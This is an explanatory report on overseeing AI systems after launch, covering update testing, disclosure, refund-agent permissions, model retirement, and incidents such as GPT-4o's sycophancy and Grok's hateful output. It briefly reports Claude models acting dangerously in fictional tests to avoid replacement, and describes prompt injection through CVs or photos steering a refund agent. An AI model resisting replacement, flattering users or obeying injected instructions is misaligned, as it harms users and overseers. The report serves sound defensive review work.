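Some of the 40 new failures may be due to chance variation between runs. The retailer can estimate how many by running the old version twice. If 30 of its correct answers turn wrong on the second run, chance could explain most of the new failures. The improvement could also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time.

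Someone should then read the 40 applications and look for a pattern. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants had taken a long break from work, and the old version judged 90 of them correctly. If 30 of the new failures and only two of the corrections are in this group, accuracy for the group drops from 90% to 62%. Accuracy for everyone else rises to about 95%, so the group's drop doesn't show in the overall figure.

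Safeguards need their own tests, because a model that follows instructions more closely may also follow an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV. A cut-off chosen for the old model may not suit the new one, which will shortlist more people if it tends to give higher scores. Accuracy tests can also miss a change in manner, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

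If the new version passes, the retailer can run both versions on live applications for a while and show recruiters only the old version's results. People then need to read only the applications on which the versions disagree, which would be 100 out of 1,000 in the example above. This comparison won't reveal the 40 that both versions get wrong, so the retailer still needs to check an occasional random sample. It can then switch over a few shops at a time, as it did at launch.

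Restoring the old version requires the old model as well as the old prompt and settings, and the provider decides how long the model stays available. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can switch on some older models in ChatGPT for a limited transition period. ChatGPT's models change quickly. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after their release, though its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that developers could still reach them through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

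Version pinning helps only if the provider has frozen the version a customer wants. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, describes chatgpt-4o-latest, an API model that gave developers the updated GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it in February 2026 and had not released a dated copy of that version. Developers who had built products on it could pin an older GPT-4o from November 2024 or move to a newer model, but they could not keep the version they had tested.

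### What users need to know

An update can pass all these tests and still surprise users. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate update opacity with software that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or monitor and reassess. After eight months of use, a firmware upgrade changes the images from the hospital's scanners, so the provider retrains the model on newer cases. The retrained model performs slightly better overall, but it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients and gives different advice on borderline cases.

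Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding when to tell users. The provider measures several qualities of the system when it goes into use and again after each update, then discloses the update if the measurements have moved too far:

disclose if Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

Here m₀ stands for the measurements at deployment and mᵢ for those after update i. Δ measures the distance between them, for example as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is a threshold chosen for the particular use. Suppose an update raises overall accuracy by one percentage point and the share of over-75s recommended for transfer by eight points. The distance is nine, so with a threshold of five the provider would tell the doctors. If the provider had measured only accuracy, the distance would be one and it would not tell them, because the rule can detect changes only in what the provider measures.

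The fixed baseline stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. But once the total crosses the threshold, every later update, however small, will trigger another disclosure unless the provider resets the baseline. Without a reset, doctors would get the stream of trivial notices that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

How much detail people need about an update depends on their role. In the stroke example, the doctor sees a short banner on the triage screen with the date of the update and the patients it affects, and can tap it for a comparison. Managers get a structured summary, and auditors get the full test results. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest covering changes in performance (especially for subgroups), changes in how often the system makes each recommendation, any new limits or known faults, and a plain explanation of why the provider made the update.

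Ferrario and Hatherley also want a record that users received the update notice. In their scenario, four days after an update, a doctor wrongly keeps a patient under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system still met its requirements, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can prove that this doctor knew about the change. A record of acknowledgement would help to show whether the doctor was told, though a doctor who acknowledged the notice may not have taken it in. They leave it to future research to test whether such notices improve decisions.

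### Giving an assistant the power to issue refunds

A model update often leaves the range of possible harms much the same, but a new tool can widen it. Suppose the retailer's customer-service assistant answers questions about deliveries and returns, and the retailer now wants it to issue refunds. At launch, the reviewer tested whether its answers were correct. Those tests are still useful, but they provide no evidence about whether it will refund the right amount to the right person.

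The reviewer can start with permissions. The assistant doesn't need access to the whole payment system. A narrow refund tool could accept an order number and an amount, check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and pay only the card used for the purchase. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires. It also favors limits built into software over instructions in a prompt. A persistent customer might persuade the assistant to ignore an instruction never to refund other people's orders, but the tool's ownership check would still block the refund.

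Spending limits should be built into the tool for the same reason. A limit of £50 per refund isn't enough, because the assistant could split a £200 refund into four, and 2,000 refunds at the limit would cost £100,000. The retailer also needs limits per order, per customer and per day. A daily limit of £2,000 would cap the loss from an overnight fault at £2,000 by morning, or £4,000 if the fault began before midnight.

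Money is hard to recover once it reaches a customer's card, so the retailer could hold each refund for a day to give staff time to cancel it. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for approval. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By those criteria, the retailer might let its assistant issue a £15 refund that staff can still cancel, but not an immediate refund of £500.

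Everything a customer sends is untrusted input. A photo of a broken toaster might contain small print telling the assistant to approve the claim, a trick known as prompt injection. When the assistant could only answer questions, the trick might have produced an embarrassing reply, but now that the assistant has a refund tool, it could trigger a payment. The reviewer should trace every route by which a customer's words or files can influence the refund tool (security specialists call this taint tracing) and try an attack along each one. In a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies, an agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when an outside chatbot instructed it to.

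The refund log needs the same kinds of detail as the hiring tool's log, including the name of anyone who approved a payment. The assistant should not be able to edit or delete entries, and it needs its own account in the payment system. If it uses a staff member's account, an investigator can't tell which of them issued a refund.

The retailer might send refunds above £50 to a person for approval. If 300 requests arrive during an eight-hour shift, that person has 96 seconds for each, without a break. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections or very quick approvals may indicate rubber-stamping. But few rejections may also mean that the assistant handles requests well, so the retailer also needs to schedule tests of the reviewer, such as an occasional request that ought to be rejected.

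The reviewer also has to consider the tools that the assistant already has. Suppose it can mark a parcel as lost so that the warehouse will look for it. On its own, this ability is harmless because a mistake wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. Once the assistant can also issue refunds, a dishonest customer could persuade it to record a parcel as lost and then pay a refund based on that record. A test of the refund tool alone would miss this. If the assistant has five tools, adding a sixth creates five new pairs to examine, as well as longer sequences of tools.

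An agent can also conflict with other agents. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain size. Both work as designed, but the first may promise a customer a refund that the second blocks. Testing the agents together would expose the conflict.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, treated connections to outside tools as a separate step when it introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. It began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not allow connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. It began to extend access to other agencies and allow some connections only after it had developed central logging and a way to connect to approved servers.

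### Guidance on reassessing agents

Singapore's digital ministry launched IMDA's governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added advice on managing changes. IMDA warns that small modifications can have large effects as a system becomes more complex, and recommends that organisations decide in advance what will trigger a review.

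IMDA lists technical triggers for a review, such as a new model or a modified tool, as well as changes in the business or the agent's setting. Odd behaviour, declining performance and new regulatory requirements should also trigger a review. The depth of the review depends on the risk. A minor change, such as refining a prompt, can have a light review. A new model or a change in the agent's autonomy may need a full governance review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

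The advice is sensible, but IMDA does not specify which tests to repeat or what result would be good enough. Its example of a minor change is also risky, as the edit to Claude Code's prompt showed. A modified tool is one of the triggers, but IMDA doesn't place new tools in any of its three categories. The refund tool should probably get at least the full review, because it lets the assistant spend the retailer's money.

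In May, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed lists the guidance's five areas of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Reviewers of the refund tool could use these as headings and list the link between refunds and lost parcels as a structural risk.

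### Retiring a system

Organisations tend to plan the launch of an AI system more carefully than its retirement. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, recommends that they have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. It also recommends that they keep an inventory of their systems and give specific people responsibility for switching off a system whose results no longer fit its intended use. NIST leaves the detailed steps to each organisation.

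A retirement review begins by finding out who and what depends on the system. In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, the ward alarms use risk scores from another vendor's tool. If the hospital switched that tool off, the alarm software might treat a missing score as a low one and give high-risk patients looser limits. An inventory may not show such a link, so engineers should check the system's logs for programs that still send it requests. They could also switch the system off for an hour, with staff standing by, to find users that nobody listed.

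A manual fallback only works if staff can still do the work. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over their tasks, and may no longer know how to carry out a critical process by hand. A retailer that has used a hiring tool for three years may have few recruiters who remember how to sort 40,000 applications without it.

The retailer needs to keep records after it retires the system, because a rejected applicant may complain later, and nobody can rerun the application once the model is unavailable. These records need to include the scores, the settings, the recruiter's decisions, the launch record and later test results. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply, Article 18 will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market.

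But under privacy law, the retailer shouldn't keep applicants' personal data longer than it needs to. It has to decide which records it must keep, how long to keep them and who may see them, and delete the rest. Copies may remain in search indexes, test sets or the vendor's backups. If the vendor used the applications to train a model, deleting the original files won't remove what the model learned from them. The surest remedy is to delete that version of the model, but the vendor may refuse unless the contract requires it.

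An AI system's access should end when the system is retired. If the retailer retires its customer-service assistant but forgets to cancel the assistant's credentials, anyone who finds them may still be able to issue refunds. IMDA recommends issuing and tracking every agent's identity through one central system, partly so that an organisation can remove identities it no longer needs.

The developer of an open-weight model can stop supporting it and publish a warning, but copies that it cannot recall may keep running for years without security fixes.

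When a company retires a model that it serves over the internet, its customers have to act by a fixed date. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, telling developers on 23 November 2026 that the model would retire on 22 January 2027 and that requests to it would fail after that date. The company recommends a replacement, advises customers to test it well in advance, and lets them download a record of which models their software uses.

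Anthropic emails customers who are actively using a retiring model through its API. The retailer bought its hiring tool from a vendor, so the email would go to the vendor. If the vendor took 40 days to choose and test a replacement, the retailer would have 20 left for its own comparison. The retailer's contract should therefore require the vendor to pass on a retirement notice at once. Cloud companies that run Claude models themselves may set different retirement dates.

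### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI underestimated how strongly some people would react to losing GPT-4o. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, for most users. It restored the old model within days after users protested. According to ITPro, chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It explained that newer models now had more of the warmth and creative ability that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even that small share amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it doesn't show how much each of them relied on the model.

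Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days around the first withdrawal. About 13% described dependence on the model for work and similar tasks, and 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. One user with a creative business called the model's removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Posts that described the change as forced or imposed were over three times as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision, though only 31 posts described it that way.

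Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, so advance notice did not prevent the protest and may have given people time to organise. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% for access to GPT-4o, and about 12% for fairer transitions, including longer notice and adequate replacements.

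Both studies used posts with the campaign's hashtag, so they can't show how many users were upset or whether the withdrawal harmed them. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and had not finished checking the results against human judgement.

Strong attachment can also be a reason to retire a model. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But an abrupt withdrawal is likely to be hardest on users who rely on a model to an unhealthy degree. Lai suggests offering archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. Continued access would prolong the reliance, so a company that wanted to end it might prefer a long transition with a fixed end date.

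### Anthropic's commitments

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to make retirement less final by keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses extensively in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, Anthropic will also write a report and interview the model about its development and use. It will record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them.

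Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to study old models. In fictional tests, some Claude models that faced replacement behaved dangerously to avoid it, so a gentler retirement might reduce that risk. The last and most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

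Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and developers can request access. After Opus 3 expressed a wish to share its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. It also acknowledges that an interview's setting can bias a model's answers.

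In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the original commitments for going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways to preserve some access to old models. Stored weights are of little use to a business whose software stopped working when the model retired, but they could help an investigator. If the hiring tool had run on a Claude model, Anthropic could in principle rerun that model to examine a disputed rejection, provided the retailer had kept the application, prompt and settings.

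## What has gone wrong between reviews

How often an organisation should repeat these reviews depends on how often and how badly approved systems fail between them. The best counts of these failures come from medicine, because the FDA publishes recalls of the devices it has authorised.

### Recalls of medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). A recall doesn't always take a device off the market, since the manufacturer can sometimes correct the fault with a software patch. The 60 devices had 182 recalls in total. Of these, 79 (43.4%) happened within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate that earlier researchers had reported for all devices cleared by the same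 route.

The 43.4% is a share of recalls, and most devices had none. The share of devices still free of recalls was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. This is a reason to check a new device closely in its first year and less often later.

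Many of the faults may have been present from the start. Manufacturers attributed 109 recalls, covering about 935,000 units, to errors in diagnosis or measurement. They attributed 44 to delayed or lost function, 27 to physical or biochemical hazards, and the remaining two to changes made after the device reached the market. An update could still have caused some of the diagnostic errors, but these figures provide little evidence that updates were the main problem.

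Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Better testing before approval might therefore have prevented some recalls.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed an overlapping list of 903 devices to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43. Half of those recalls came more than 458 days after approval. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed once the researchers allowed for other features. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if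 it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one, and the ranges around those estimates overlap almost entirely.

The most often reported problem with recalled devices was how people used them, which affected 12 of the 43. A manufacturer can't easily find such problems in its own tests, because they may appear only when a hospital uses the device in a setting the manufacturer didn't expect.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the figures from Lee and colleagues. Recalls also undercount failures. The researchers left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, and an unmeasured decline in performance does not lead to a recall.

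### Clinical systems that stayed the same

Researchers can measure decline directly by following a system that nobody has altered. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four such systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The systems made about 1.8 million predictions in total.

The study assesses two qualities of predictions separately. AUROC measures how well a system ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures whether the stated risks are right. For example, about 20 in every 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% should have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that the high stated risks are too high and the low ones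 too low.

| What the system predicts | AUROC before launch | AUROC after six months | Slope before launch | Slope in first six months | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

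In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration worsened while the ranking of patients still looked sound. A reviewer who checked only AUROC after six months would probably have passed both. But if the ward team looks at every patient whose predicted risk is above a set threshold, poor calibration changes how many patients it sees.

Over the first three months, the average slope was already 0.08 below its level before launch, and over the first nine months it was 0.14 below. A yearly review would have found the decline months after it became measurable. A rule requiring re-review after an update would not have helped, because there was no update.

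The decline was more closely linked to missing and late data than to changes in the patients. The ward system, for instance, increasingly made predictions before recent vital signs or laboratory results had arrived. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately but may wait up to eight weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Kopanitsa studied only four systems and left out any that staff had retrained or adjusted, so the results don't cover well-maintained systems.

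Other recent work suggests that a model's ranking often holds up better over time than its calibration. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a model of severe tooth loss, built on 2016 survey data, to surveys up to 2024 without changing it. AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but actual cases dropped from about 101% of the number predicted to 79%.

Whether a model seems to have improved or deteriorated can depend on the measure used. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that was trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and run on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily bed error, which measures how far it misjudged demand for beds, rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of that increase is to be expected, because the 0.04 comes from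 the training data. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Retraining twice a year raised AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every quarter did no better.

Some models still perform well after many years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study by Hong Kong researchers, trained a model on 2008 admissions and tested it on patients from 2018. The model's AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 admissions. The other studies found the larger changes in calibration, which this study did not report for the comparison.

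These results are more useful than an older, often-quoted figure from Vela and colleagues, who found that 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs got worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The pairs came from many fields, and even small declines counted.

### An update that flattered users

Chatbots change far more often than hospital systems, and their developers have published accounts of several failures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of a failed update. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, which includes validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions.

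OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The company reviewed the update with automated tests and safety checks, had experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Staff chose to rely on the good scores over the experts' impressions.

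OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day. The fault lasted roughly five days in a product used by 500 million people each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns but did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

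OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to hold back a launch over behaviour problems even when other results looked good. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it said it would announce small updates in future.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI edited Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries or the streaming service HBO, and users posted examples.

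xAI had a review process for such edits, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). By late the next day the company had investigated and reversed the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had blamed an employee's unapproved edit for another episode in February. This time it promised to publish its prompts, add checks that employees couldn't bypass, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

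Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a code update brought old instructions back into use. Staff noticed the answers the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. In the explanation, xAI doesn't say whether anyone had reviewed the update. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

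Someone reading Grok's old instructions might not have seen the danger in all of them. One was not to fear offending "politically correct" people, but another was only to match the tone and context of a post. On a thread full of hate speech, that second instruction led Grok to join in. xAI found the lines responsible only by running experiments on the prompt. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Testing the bot on hostile threads would have been a better check than reading the instructions.

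### Faults in Claude's servers and in Claude Code

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces its trouble with Claude in the late summer of 2025 to three bugs in the computers that run it. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Another bug put occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

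The last of the three appeared after an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a fault in the way Claude picks its next word. In August, they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault. A reviewer who looked only at the new code would have had little reason to suspect the deeper fault.

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and releases them to a small group first. The tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company didn't investigate until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own services on 16 September, six weeks after the error began. It promised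 more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use.

In the spring of 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse. According to Anthropic, one of them introduced a bug that erased the assistant's earlier reasoning and was live for 15 days. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Only resumed sessions triggered it, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for the company to reproduce at first.

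The instruction to be less wordy had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction reduced performance by 3%. The company's tests had detected a slight loss of quality from the lower default for reasoning effort, but it judged the extra speed worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision after 34 days. It now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt. It also plans to gradually release changes that might reduce quality and have more staff use the public version.

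### A habit that grew over several versions

Some changes are too small to notice in any one version. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI measured the increase at the time and didn't find it especially alarming. It looked again after GPT-5.4, when the mentions had become more obvious to staff and users.

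The cause was the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit had also spread to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which developed the same habit.

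The goblins were harmless, but a reward intended for one setting had changed behaviour elsewhere, and the company took about four months to find out why. A slow increase in flattery could have spread in the same way.

### Which oversight would have caught them

The table sorts the cases by cause. A "yes" means that a suitable check could have exposed the fault. The answers are judgements made with hindsight, which makes a "yes" easier to claim.

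| Cause | Case | Review at the original launch | Re-review at the change | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence at approval | Some recalled medical devices | Yes, with clinical testing | No | Yes, but only after patients were exposed |
| Missing and late data | Four hospital systems | No | No, because nobody changed the software | Yes, by counting missing inputs |
| Retraining | GPT-4o, April 2025 | No | Yes, with a test for sycophancy | Yes, within about three days |
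| Retraining | Goblins, 2025–26 | No | Yes, by comparing with a much older version | Yes, though the cause took months to find |
| Unauthorised prompt edit | Grok, May 2025 | No | Yes, if nobody could bypass it | Yes |
| Code update that revived old instructions | Grok, July 2025 | No | Yes, with hostile test posts | Yes, within hours |
| Server faults | Claude, August–September 2025 | No | Perhaps, with more sensitive tests | Yes, with tests on live servers |
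| Changes to settings, code and prompt | Claude Code, March–April 2026 | No | Partly, as the broader prompt tests showed | Yes, though users noticed first |

A review at the original launch could not have prevented any of the chatbot failures, because each came from a later change. This supports re-review after a change. But OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their changes, and their tests measured the wrong things or weren't sensitive enough. Requiring a review after every change would have made little difference to GPT-4o unless the review had included a test for sycophancy or given more weight to the experts' doubts.

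Calendar reviews do badly against short faults. If a fault can begin at any time, the chance that a scheduled review falls while it is live is roughly its length divided by the interval between reviews. For the six-week routing error and a yearly review, that is:

42 ÷ 365 ≈ 12%

With quarterly reviews, the chance rises to about 46%. A yearly review would have had about a 0.2% chance of falling within Grok's 16 hours. A slow decline like the one in the hospital systems doesn't go away, so a fixed review would find it eventually if it measured calibration.

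Monitoring could have exposed every case, but in practice much of it consisted of users complaining. Internal company records give a more balanced picture. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Automated monitors detected 61.7% of the incidents in generative AI services. Customers or engineers reported the other 38.3%, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

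Bad answers were especially likely to be reported by users. A monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but detecting that an answer has become worse is harder. Poor answers were the main symptom in 10.7% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, and most of the rest involved slow or failing services and failed deployments. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the serious incidents, wrong or missing settings 24.5% and code bugs 21.5%. A review of the model would have been unlikely to catch these problems. The data end before the recent growth in AI agents, and nearly half the services were still in development or preview.

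### What the known cases leave out

The chatbot cases come from three companies with huge numbers of users, who noticed the faults and complained in public. A hiring tool that became slightly harsher on older applicants would produce no such outcry. Companies also choose which failures to explain, so published accounts probably overrepresent conspicuous faults that the companies had already fixed.

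Failures that reviews prevented are missing too. If OpenAI's testers blocked ten bad updates before they discounted their instincts about this one, the public would see only the one that was released. Comparing devices with and without clinical testing indirectly estimates what reviews prevent, but companies that run clinical studies may also build better devices.

It is also unclear how many updates went well. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch a year earlier. If the sycophantic update was among them, one in five failed. A sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. Microsoft's figures don't show how many updates went well either, because the company withheld the actual numbers of incidents.

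A regulator or a large buyer could better estimate how often approved systems later fail their launch tests by choosing systems at random and repeating the tests after three, six and twelve months, whether or not anyone had complained. If about 5% fail within a year, they would need to test roughly 460 systems to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. Developers would also have to disclose how many updates they released, how many they reviewed, and how many they held back because of what a review found.

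Those figures would show how often systems fail but not which kind of oversight works best. To find that out, someone would have to randomly assign systems to, say, yearly reviews or continuous monitoring, and record how many failures reached users and how long they lasted. Such a trial would need about 900 systems in each group to detect a fall in the yearly failure rate from 5% to 2.5%. That is nearly twice as many AI-enabled medical devices as Lee and colleagues found on the FDA's entire list. The trial could instead compare individual hospitals' installations of those devices, but it would then need more than 900 in each group, because a fault in one product can affect every hospital that uses it.

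## What counts as a material change

A developer that released 100 updates in a year could honestly report five significant changes or fifty, depending on the definition it used. The definition also determines how often a system needs a re-review. Lawmakers and AI companies have based their definitions on the size of a change, lists of events, shifts in a system's behaviour and changes in its purpose.

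### The AI Act's two-part test

The EU's AI Act calls a material change to a high-risk system a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3*, a change made after the system goes on sale or into use must meet two conditions to qualify. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

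Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, so a change can qualify without altering the model. If the vendor of the retailer's hiring tool removed the button that lets recruiters overrule a ranking, human oversight would be weaker even though the rankings stayed the same.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the existing customer keeps using the system. Whoever made the change becomes the provider, so if the retailer's HR department made it, the retailer takes on duties that used to be the vendor's.

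The definition also determines when most systems already on the market come under the rules. These systems are covered only after a significant change in design, which the Act's preamble equates with a substantial modification. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027, a month before the rules begin, could avoid them for years if none of its updates counts as a substantial modification, so it has a strong reason to call its updates routine.

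The wording is open to dispute because the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the preamble, includes changes that "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3 requires an actual effect. The recital's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. Moving the hiring tool to a new operating system would probably not change any rankings, but a one-line edit to its prompt could change thousands.

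It is also hard to show that an update has affected compliance while most of the technical standards are missing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider set them out at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed another paragraph of Article 43 but not this one. A vendor that retrains its tool by hand once a year can probably rely on a similar exception, because Article 3 does not treat any change the provider planned as a substantial modification.

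This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that for most Annex III uses the provider approves its own list of future changes.

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems who wrote the CERRE paper, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that first assessment. If a vendor assessed its applicant-ranking tool for any job and with any successor to its current language model, it would seldom have to repeat the assessment. But it would need evidence covering all those jobs and models, and good results in ranking shop assistants prove little about how well the tool ranks accountants. A narrower assessment costs less, but more of the later changes will need reassessment, often by the customer.

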